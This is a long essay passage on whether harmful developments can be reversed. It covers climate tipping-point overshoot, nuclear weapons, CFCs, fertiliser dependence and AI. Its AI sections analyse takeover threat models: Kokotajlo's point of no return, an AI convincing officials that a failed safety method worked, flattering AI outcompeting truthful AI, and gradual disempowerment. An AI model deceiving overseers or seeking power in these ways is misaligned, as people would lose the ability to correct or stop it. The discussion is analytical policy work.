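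They then modelled the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, assuming that it would collapse if warming stayed above 4°C. In one run, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 million cubic metres a second to 2 million and did not recover. In another run, warming peaked at 6°C but settled at 1.5°C after 1,150 years. The circulation weakened sharply but recovered, because warming fell below 4°C before the collapse was complete. Returning to 4°C would not have been enough, because the circulation needed time below that threshold to recover.

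For a smooth rise and fall in the shape of a parabola, the system is safe if

χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, τ (tau) is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance, and χ (chi) is the height of the overshoot divided by the distance between the final level and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5°C, warming settles at 1.5°C, and the system takes 50 years to recover from a disturbance. Warming can then exceed the threshold by up to 1°C if it stays above it for 200 years, but by only up to 0.25°C if it stays there for 400 years.

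The time available differs greatly between systems. In the models, people could overshoot the thresholds for the Atlantic circulation and the ice cap for several centuries, but those for the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest for only decades or a few years. Ritchie and colleagues chose these thresholds from uncertain published ranges, so the figures are better evidence that delay matters than of how long the real delays would be.

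Peter Cox, one of the four researchers, told Mongabay in *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that the results mean "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Lade, who did not take part in the research, worried that people might misread the results as permission to wait a century. Both responses are reasonable, because the delay gives people time to act but also lets them postpone action without seeing any immediate harm. The atmospheric physicist Grant Allen, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of climate tipping points*, said the study suggests that such shifts may not be sudden and irreversible, at least over periods of several years.

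### Kokotajlo's point of no return

A point of no return is the last moment at which people could still prevent or reverse an outcome with the means they have. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020) applies this idea to a future in which AI systems gain political control of the world. Kokotajlo argues that people who want to prevent such a takeover should plan for the day when they lose most of their power to do so, which could come years before the takeover itself. For example, someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years might think she has time for a ten-year course of training, but if the point of no return is eight years away, she will finish two years too late.

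Kokotajlo gives three examples:

- A laboratory has a superhuman AI under containment, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown, while research on safety falls behind.
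- People with powerful persuasion tools make public debate so partisan that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, even though AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

None of these involves a failure of physical control on the day in question. In the example of profitable AI, people could still switch the systems off if enough of them agreed. Kokotajlo's point of no return therefore includes changes that are too costly or unpopular to undo, as well as those that are impossible to undo. He adds that influence may fade over several years rather than in a day, and that this may already have begun.

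He evidently doesn't think it has faded completely. According to Lawfare, he and his co-authors have since proposed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy for delaying superintelligence.

### Whether output would rise first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo argues that economic growth might accelerate too late to warn people before they lose their influence. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from new AI abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. Suppose AI able to replace most office workers arrives in 2030, and companies need four years to reorganise around it. Growth then jumps in 2034. If AI able to manipulate a government arrives in 2032 and needs only one year to do so, the point of no return comes in 2033, before the jump in growth, even though the ability behind it appeared later.

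Kokotajlo suggests several reasons the economic delay might be longer. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction could afford an AI adviser that costs a million dollars a day, but if that AI did only one person's work, it would have to become 5,000 times cheaper to compete with a worker who earns 200 dollars a day. Companies also have to design products, test them and build factories, and regulation may slow them down. Conquest can be faster. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so it hardly affects the economy.

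If the method meant to make an AI safe had failed, the AI might only need to convince officials that it had worked, without conquering anything. Some respected people would probably already be saying so, and the AI could support them. Those who wanted more safeguards would lose the argument, and the output figures would not show that this had happened.

Kokotajlo says these possible stories aren't conclusive, though he argues that the more of them there are, the likelier it is that at least one comes true before growth accelerates. But one could write an equally long list of ways growth might accelerate first, so the number of stories is weak evidence of which order is more probable. The stories do make it unsafe to assume that growth will accelerate first.

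Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output was still close to its long-term trend, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already rising by 1700, citing world population growth of 0.18 per cent a year, up from 0.09 per cent. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held.

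The critic may be right about the trend, but growth of 0.18 per cent a year adds only 9 per cent in fifty years, and people alive in 1700 had no statistics that could have revealed such a small change. If Europe's dominance had passed a point of no return by then, nobody could have known it from output, even if output growth had begun to rise.

Whether European colonisation had passed a point of no return depends on what people wanted to reverse. European empires lost most of their colonies in the three decades after 1945, so their rule was reversible, though only after a very long time. But the populations and languages of the Americas did not return to what they had been in 1491. Kokotajlo writes only that changing the outcome would have been much harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500, and he advises against relying heavily on the comparison.

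Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output, was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy each generation of AI and affect the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists.

The main question is how quickly useful AI spreads compared with how quickly it improves. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, estimates a 50 per cent chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90 per cent of office and other knowledge work from AI that surpasses the greatest human geniuses in most fields. He expects AI with roughly human abilities to take longer than that to spread. This partly supports Kokotajlo, because a far more capable generation of AI would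 arrive before the economy showed the full effect of an earlier one. But the earlier generation may already have spread widely by then, and a few percentage points of extra growth would be enough to set off a statistical alarm.

### Whether there is a single point

Other critics questioned the idea of a point of no return itself. In the discussion below *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one critic gave the example of a ball falling towards a net. Ignoring air resistance, a one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 metres per second in every second of its fall. A net that can hold a momentum of 49 kilogram-metres per second can stop it for the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it for the first ten. The ball therefore has a point of no return only in relation to a particular net.

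The same is true of the system in the delay equation. Lowering μ to a negative value creates a new resting place for x and a new limit above which x runs away. How long people can wait depends on how far below the threshold they can push μ:

| Lowest μ that people can achieve | Last moment at which it works | x at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | 15.7 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 29.4 | 1 |

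People with the strongest remedy have nearly twice as long as people with the weakest, although both are dealing with the same system.

The critic also doubted that people would lose their influence over AI at any identifiable moment. They lost some of it when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on making AI safe, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Although a takeover would have a definite date, the date of the point of no return depends on which alternative histories one considers feasible.

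Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return in relation to a particular group, "we", and its current influence. Losses before today therefore don't count, and the point comes when most of the remaining influence has gone. This answers the objection about the Greeks but creates another difficulty. Suppose a group's influence halves every five years, and the group passes the point of no return when it has lost 90 per cent of what it has today. That point is about seventeen years away. If the group measures again next year, starting from its influence then, the point will still be about seventeen years away. Steady decline has no natural end point, just as exponential growth has no bend, so the group would have to fix both the starting level and the remedy it has in mind.

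People may disagree about whether growth is irreversible if they could reverse it but are unwilling to. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* separates a hard point of no return, after which AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, from a soft one, after which people could switch them off but governments no longer have the will to. It argues that the soft point will probably come first and will be about as hard to recover from. As a small example of this reluctance, one reader mentioned that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it.

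Another reader objected that political will fluctuates. A government with no interest in stopping AI today might want to stop it after mass unemployment, or a Chinese leader might decide to force the issue in international negotiations. The writer answered that he meant a later stage, when AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left. That stage would be a point of no return, but a lack of political will alone isn't one. A temporary lack of will can still have permanent consequences if AI improves so quickly that the hard point passes before the will returns.

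### How people could pass it unnoticed

Suppose an observer of the delay equation can push μ only slightly below the threshold, to −0.0001. Her last chance comes at time 15.7, when x is moving within about 1 per cent of its slowest speed. Her plot of x from the beginning shows a line that rose steeply at first and is now almost flat, so she might well conclude that the system has settled down. Nothing happens to x at that moment to reveal her mistake, because she has lost only the ability to change its future course with her remedy.

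Sometimes a system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it approaches the threshold, which can serve as a warning. In the equation with r + x − x³, a small disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade when r is 0.38 as when r is 0. Ritchie and colleagues estimate this recovery time from how closely each measurement resembles the one before it. The method requires a long series of comparable measurements, but nobody has one for human control over technology, or even an agreed way to measure that control.

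People can also believe they have passed a point of no return when they haven't. In 1940 doctors had no drug that could cure tuberculosis. Some patients they considered incurable lived until the end of the decade, when doctors had begun using streptomycin, and recovered. Those patients had not passed a point of no return in 1940, but nobody could have known that, because their recovery depended on a drug that scientists had not yet discovered.

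The most direct evidence comes from trying a remedy. When OpenAI shut down the models that had attacked Hugging Face, it showed that it could still stop them. Nobody has yet tried to make every leading AI company stop at once, which is closer to what Kokotajlo's examples would require. If governments tried this and failed, they would learn that the remedy did not work that day, but not when it had stopped working or whether a stronger one still could.

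## Whether knowledge and equipment can be given up

Even if governments stopped every leading AI company, somebody could start again as long as the methods, skills and machines survived. Many people assume they would survive because they believe technology never goes backwards. This claim, about the stock of technology, is one of the four that "irreversible" growth can mean. Kevin Kelly defended a bold version of it in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He took a page of farm tools from an 1890s mail-order catalogue and found that somebody still made every one of them.

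Kelly's finding is compatible with large reversals, because a tool that only a few enthusiasts buy has little effect on the world. People can also lose one part of a technology, such as the equipment, and keep another, such as the knowledge. Engineers still know how to build a supersonic airliner, but the factories that built Concorde have turned to other work and most of the people who built it have retired. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003.

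### What designers of nuclear weapons can't write down

Skill is easier to lose than knowledge because much of it is not written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance.

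In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that people could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to repeat much of the original invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three kinds of evidence in the paper, which was reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

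The physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, understood the principle before they started, and some expected the design to be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of their problems were practical. They had to learn to cast plutonium without ruining the crucible, for example, and they hired an entomologist because he was used to handling tiny samples. In eighteen months they used more than 20,000 castings of high explosive in tests and rejected many more.

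MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs only approximated a real explosion, so they needed judgement, which they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, the two sociologists estimated that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers. Some older designers remembered a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, when their colleagues grew more trusting of the programs. A test after the pause showed that those colleagues had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

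The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but the British copy took five years. Its makers never found a way to stop the explosive parts from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers took several years to master.

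### Whether rebuilding is faster than discovery

These delays have other possible causes. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more work than the design, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can separate the two tasks in the record. They also point out that many designers opposed a test ban and so had a motive to say that nothing could replace testing. But neither the designers who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists disputed the importance of tacit knowledge.

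A stronger objection is that people who rebuild something already know that it can be done. The Soviet government paid for only a modest research effort until Hiroshima, and then made the bomb its top priority. Later programmes could also choose one route, whereas the Americans had developed two materials and two designs. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had. Some of the skills would survive disarmament, because nuclear power stations need people who can handle plutonium, and mining companies need people who can shape an explosion. All the well-documented programmes also aimed at more than one crude bomb. A group that bought the material might be able to skip most of the work, though nobody is known to have tried.

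MacKenzie and Spinardi accept most of this, and their remaining argument is about how long rebuilding would take. If rebuilding an arsenal takes five years and inspectors need one year to discover the attempt, other governments have four years to respond, but if rebuilding takes six months, they have none. Losing the skill is therefore useful even if people could eventually recover it.

Nobody has fully tested the argument, because the nuclear powers never stopped training designers. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but by 2020 it was planning a new warhead based on previously tested designs. Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, suggests in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that permanently ending a weapons programme would take much more than lost skill. He treats a programme as a system of materials, abilities, institutions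 and meanings, all of which people would have to undo.

### The cost of remaking Fogbank

American engineers did have to relearn one part of the work, which was making a secret material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. A government factory in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set out to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that few records of the process existed and that almost everybody who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old production equipment.

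NNSA built a new plant and reconstructed the process from the records, but in March 2007 it found problems with its final batches. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, citing a Los Alamos journal article, that the new Fogbank was too pure. The old process had left an impurity that the warhead needed. Engineers changed the process to put the impurity back, and NNSA recertified it in 2008.

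The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and arrived in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing an alternative material, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

Lost skill was only part of the problem. The new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA made too little use of the pilot plant in the meantime. It had also dropped the idea of an alternative material in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argued that bad planning had done at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff.

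The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole refurbishment to cost, and NNSA later said that the new material was at least as good as the old. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that written records can omit something essential, but it gives little reason to think that a determined government can't recover what was left out.

### The loss of tools in Tasmania

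Small populations may lose skills without anyone deciding to give them up. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's population of about 4,000 had one of the simplest toolkits on record. They had none of the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers or fish hooks, and they no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had used.

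The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in 2004. In his model, everybody in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but luck and experiment scatter the results, and β measures how widely. Occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher, which happens more often if there are more learners. Average skill in each generation then changes by

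Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill holds steady when the two parts are equal, at a population of

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The harder a skill is to copy, the larger α/β is, and the more people it takes to preserve it:

| α/β | Population needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,700 |
| 9 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

By this reckoning, 4,000 people would keep or improve their simpler skills and gradually lose the harder ones.

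Archaeologists have questioned both the model and its application to Tasmania. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the toolkits of hunters and gatherers depend mainly on how they live and how risky their environment is, so a simple toolkit may have been all that Tasmanians needed. The model also assumes that people search the whole population for the best teacher, but Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued in 2016 that people rarely do this. They also found little archaeological evidence that Tasmanians had lost technology. Apart from bone tools, most of the missing items may never have reached the island.

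A better-documented case comes from northern Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inughuit. The survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows until migrants from Baffin Island reached them in the 1860s and taught them to make these things again. The loss lasted about forty years and ended because other people still knew how to make them.

With eight billion people in contact with one another, the world is very unlikely to lose a common skill in this way. But Henrich's model depends on how many people are learning a particular skill, and for some skills that number is tiny even now. A few dozen weapons designers, for example, would be a small population.

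### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous story of a country choosing to give up a technology comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon made their own, and by the end of the century, according to Perrin, the country probably had more guns than any other in the world. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then brought the gunsmiths under central control and licensed fewer and fewer orders. Perrin thought that warriors disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman. Writing in an age of nuclear weapons, he presented the story as proof that people can give up a technology they already have.

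Historians have since corrected much of this account. The shoguns never banned guns. Feudal lords kept them in their armouries, schools taught marksmanship, and farmers used large numbers of them to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. The historian David Howell has shown that the authorities treated the farmers' guns mainly as farm tools, and that for a long time the farmers did too, since they rarely fired them at officials during protests.

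Japan largely stopped fighting wars, but it did not give up guns to the same extent. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, the country had more than two centuries of peace, so gunsmiths had little reason to improve their weapons. The shoguns kept the lords obedient by making their families live in the capital, in effect as hostages. The sea and tight limits on foreign contact also helped keep the peace.

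The restraint ended when Japan could no longer keep foreigners away. An American squadron forced its way into Edo Bay in 1853, and Japanese lords began to buy and manufacture modern guns. In 1868 they fought a civil war with these weapons.

### The phase-out of CFCs

Governments achieved a much clearer reversal with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. By the late 1980s, companies were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

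In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, with a few exemptions, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Chemical companies had substitutes for nearly every use, and some of them expected to profit from the change. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a government gained little by refusing to join. A fund paid to convert factories in poorer countries. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

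People still knew how to make CFCs after official production stopped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The violation lasted for years, but scientists could detect it from the air without entering any factories.

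The table compares the two deliberate reversals:

| | Tokugawa firearms | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The shoguns | Governments, by treaty |
| Substitute | Swords and bows, in a country at peace | Other chemicals for nearly every use |
| What restrained rivals | Hostages at home, and distance from foreign powers | Trade restrictions, payments and measurements of the air |
| Whether it lasted | About 250 years, for military use only | Since 1987, with one large known violation |

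In both cases the decision-makers controlled nearly all the producers, and those who gave something up could manage without it. Above all, a rival who cheated could not gain much, or others could notice in time. That last condition no longer held in Japan once American warships arrived, and the reversal soon ended. Neither reversal relied on ignorance, so people can stop acting on knowledge without losing it.

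### Which parts of AI could be withdrawn

Published methods cannot be taken back. Anyone can read the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 how it had trained its reasoning model R1, other groups reproduced parts of the method within weeks. Governments could restrict future papers, but they could not delete every copy of those already published.

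*Copied model weights* are almost as hard to withdraw. Weights are the numbers that training sets in a model, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. DeepSeek released R1's 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts, pointed out that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a model once the public can download it. The developer can stop distributing the model and websites can delete it, but people will still have the copies they downloaded. A company can still delete its weights if it has kept them to itself and nobody has stolen them.

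Developers may be able to limit what a released model can do, but only before they release it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in, although they could still use such information when a user included it with a question.

*Trained staff* hold the tacit knowledge. Papers seldom explain every failure engineers meet when training a model on tens of thousands of chips, so a company that dismissed its engineers would lose some of that knowledge. But the engineers could take it to other employers, and the last of them might not retire for decades. AI also weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that machines sometimes take over what used to be tacit skill, and AI systems already write and debug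 the programs that train their successors. If copies of those systems survived, newcomers could learn from them.

Governments could restrict chip factories most easily. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. In October 2025 the two companies marked the start of production of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but these chips still had to go to Taiwan for the final stage of assembly. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore together stop most new supply, at enormous cost to their own economies.

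That power may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, so if the Shenzhen team took five, it would be another case of a technology being rebuilt faster than it was first developed. Unlike the Soviet bomb designers, the team included people who had done the work before.

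*Data centres* are easy to find, because the largest use as much electricity as a city, and a power company can cut them off in minutes. But they are fairly quick to replace. Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it turned an empty factory in Memphis into a working data centre in 122 days. A government that closed a data centre without taking the chips would gain only a few months.

| Part of AI | How far governments could withdraw it | How people could restore it |
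|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Hardly at all | No need |
| Released weights | Hardly at all | Copy them again |
| Unreleased weights | Completely, if nobody has stolen them | Train a new model, over months |
| Trained staff | Slowly, as people retire | Practise, perhaps with help from AI |
| Chip factories | Largely, if a few governments agree | Years of building and learning |
| Data centres | Quickly | Months, if the chips survive |

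A reversal would therefore have to begin with equipment, as it did with CFCs. A few governments have power over most producers, but the other conditions are much harder to meet. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, whereas companies that gave up advanced AI would have to go back to human labour or simpler software. A rival who secretly kept using it might gain a large commercial or military advantage, so each government would want strong proof that the others had stopped.

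Closing the chip factories would also leave the existing chips running. If a tenth of them broke down every year and nobody could replace them, about two thirds would still work after four years. Researchers could also learn to do more with each chip. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years, and the surviving chips could do about forty times the work that all the chips could do at the start. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers need chips for their experiments too. But a ban that covered only new chips could leave AI improving for years, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres.

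## How dependence and concentrated power limit later choices

If inspectors found every data centre, they could have the power cut off, but by then people might depend on the machines too much to let them. Marcus blames greed for people's failure to shut AI off today, but dependence could be another obstacle. Switching off some older technologies, for example, would starve a large part of humanity.

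### What giving up synthetic fertiliser would take

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use the nitrogen in air, even though air is mostly nitrogen. For centuries farmers spread manure, or grew beans and clover, whose roots shelter bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia, a nitrogen compound that plants can use, from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. The company BASF opened the first factory to make ammonia this way in 1913.

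The energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimated in 2022 that without this process farmers could not feed 40 to 50 per cent of the people now alive. With a world population of 8.3 billion, that is 3.3 to 4.2 billion people. The estimate assumes that people keep farming and eating roughly as they do now.

BASF could have closed its synthetic nitrogen factory in 1913 without anyone going hungry. People came to depend on synthetic nitrogen later, as larger harvests fed more people, who then needed those harvests. In 1950 there were 2.5 billion people, and farmers used about 4 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year. They now use more than 100 million. Nobody chose this dependence, since each farmer only decided whether the extra grain would sell for more than the fertiliser cost. To say when the dependence began, people would have to agree on how large a famine the loss of synthetic nitrogen would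 need to cause.

If every ammonia factory closed tomorrow, nitrogen left in the soil would support part of the next harvest, and the world's grain stocks would last nearly four months at the normal rate of use. In 2021, Sri Lanka's president banned imports of synthetic fertiliser. *Foreign Policy* reported that rice production fell by 20 per cent within six months, and that Sri Lanka, which had been growing its own rice, had to import 450 million dollars' worth. The government lifted most of the ban that November. Sri Lanka could buy rice abroad because farmers elsewhere still used fertiliser, but no country would have rice to sell if the whole world stopped using it at once.

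Giving up synthetic nitrogen gradually would be slow, but less deadly than stopping suddenly. Crops absorb only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and about a third of the world's cereals go to animals, so people could manage with less nitrogen if they wasted less and ate less meat. They could also grow more beans and recycle sewage. Barbieri and colleagues calculated in 2021 that farmers would produce 36 per cent less food if they all switched to organic methods, which exclude synthetic nitrogen. With changes to diets, livestock and waste, the researchers thought that 40 to 60 per cent of farmland could switch. To go further, people would need a new source of nitrogen or a smaller population.

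Other dependencies, unlike dependence on wheat, rest on agreement and can be ended by it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Britain settled a long dispute over them by law in 1846, and the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. A company that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. But in 1886 the railways of the American South agreed to change together, and in about two days their workers moved one rail inwards by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track.

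AI could create both kinds of dependence. A bank might keep using it only because its rivals do, in which case it could stop if they all stopped. If the bank had also dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand, it would still lack those staff even if its rivals agreed to stop.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a deeper dependence, in which society continues to function but no longer needs people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose the leverage that came with it, and their votes and purchases may soon count for less too, even if no AI system seeks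 power.

The argument starts with the economy, where about 60 per cent of American output pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Shops sell what people like because people have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. If AI can do nearly all of that work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose business to companies that don't. Students will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will make people even less useful.

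People might not notice because they could be getting richer at the same time. Suppose that the economy triples every ten years while people's share of its income falls, with the rest going to AI systems and to organisations that run without people:

| Year | Size of the economy | People's share | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| 20 | 900 | 25% | 225 |
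| 30 | 2,700 | 5% | 135 |

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. People grow steadily richer for twenty years. When their income then falls, they are still better off than at the start, but they control only a twentieth of the economy.

A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey without force, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will carry out his orders. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" when its government gets most of its money from a source like oil and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated its police would depend on its citizens even less. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it remained a democracy after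 finding oil in 1969, but Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

Citizens might see few signs of this change. Crime and petty corruption could fall and public services improve. Elections would still take place, but the politicians who won might rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain what the laws meant. Protest would remain legal but lose much of its force, because strikes put little pressure on a government that doesn't need the strikers' work.

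A belief that ruins everyone who holds it eventually dies out, which has limited how harmful a culture's lasting beliefs can be. If AI systems wrote most books and films and talked mainly to one another, ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character.

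This example did little damage and shows only that AI can help preserve a pattern nobody intended. A larger shift could be hard to notice because culture also shapes what people want. People would have more to read and watch than ever, and those who grew up with the changed culture might not miss what it had displaced. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them.

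An obvious remedy for one of these losses may make another worse. If wages disappear, a government can tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. If people rely on the state to protect their culture from AI, officials gain more control over what people read.

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting such changes by measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Labour's share alone is an ambiguous sign, because in the United States it began to fall around 2000, long before AI could have caused it.

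### Objections to the argument

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people don't need wages to have an income. If machines do all the work and earn nothing, all of the economy's income goes to the people who own the machines. If machines do earn something, governments can tax it. The owners can also decide what AI produces, including books and films. People's share in the table above would then stay close to 100 per cent, though very few people might hold most of it.

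Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. If AI did what its developers intended, he thinks this would be about ten times more likely than everyone losing power. The difference might matter little to somebody with no job and no shares, but it affects whether anyone could reverse the change. A few hundred owners could still do so if they wanted to, and other people would know whom to persuade.

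Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and people can keep a formal title after losing the power that came with it. British tax inspectors still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King has no say in how the government spends the money. The monarchy is weaker evidence that such a loss of power would go unnoticed, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II fled during a revolution in 1688.

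Davidson also thinks people can deal with the problem as it develops, with better understanding and more capable AI to help them. Kulveit complains in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that researchers often put the problem aside by leaving it to future AI. Who is right depends on whether people see the problem while they still have the influence to correct it. In the table, anyone who watched people's share of income would have a warning in the first decade, but watching only the income would give no warning until after year 20. Demographers who compared growth rates instead of population totals had a similar advantage over the doomsday formula.

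Davidson doubts the argument, but he describes more concretely than the paper does how people might fail to notice. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies sell more of it. People who worry about this use AI less and start fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Some providers still offer truthful AI, but other people dismiss its warnings as attacks on their way of life.

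Other critics question whether a loss of influence would be bad. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI that reliably served human interests could give people more of what they want, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, pointed out that the aristocracy lost much of its influence during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, so how reassuring the comparison is depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter as much as ours, and on how they would treat people who had lost power to them.

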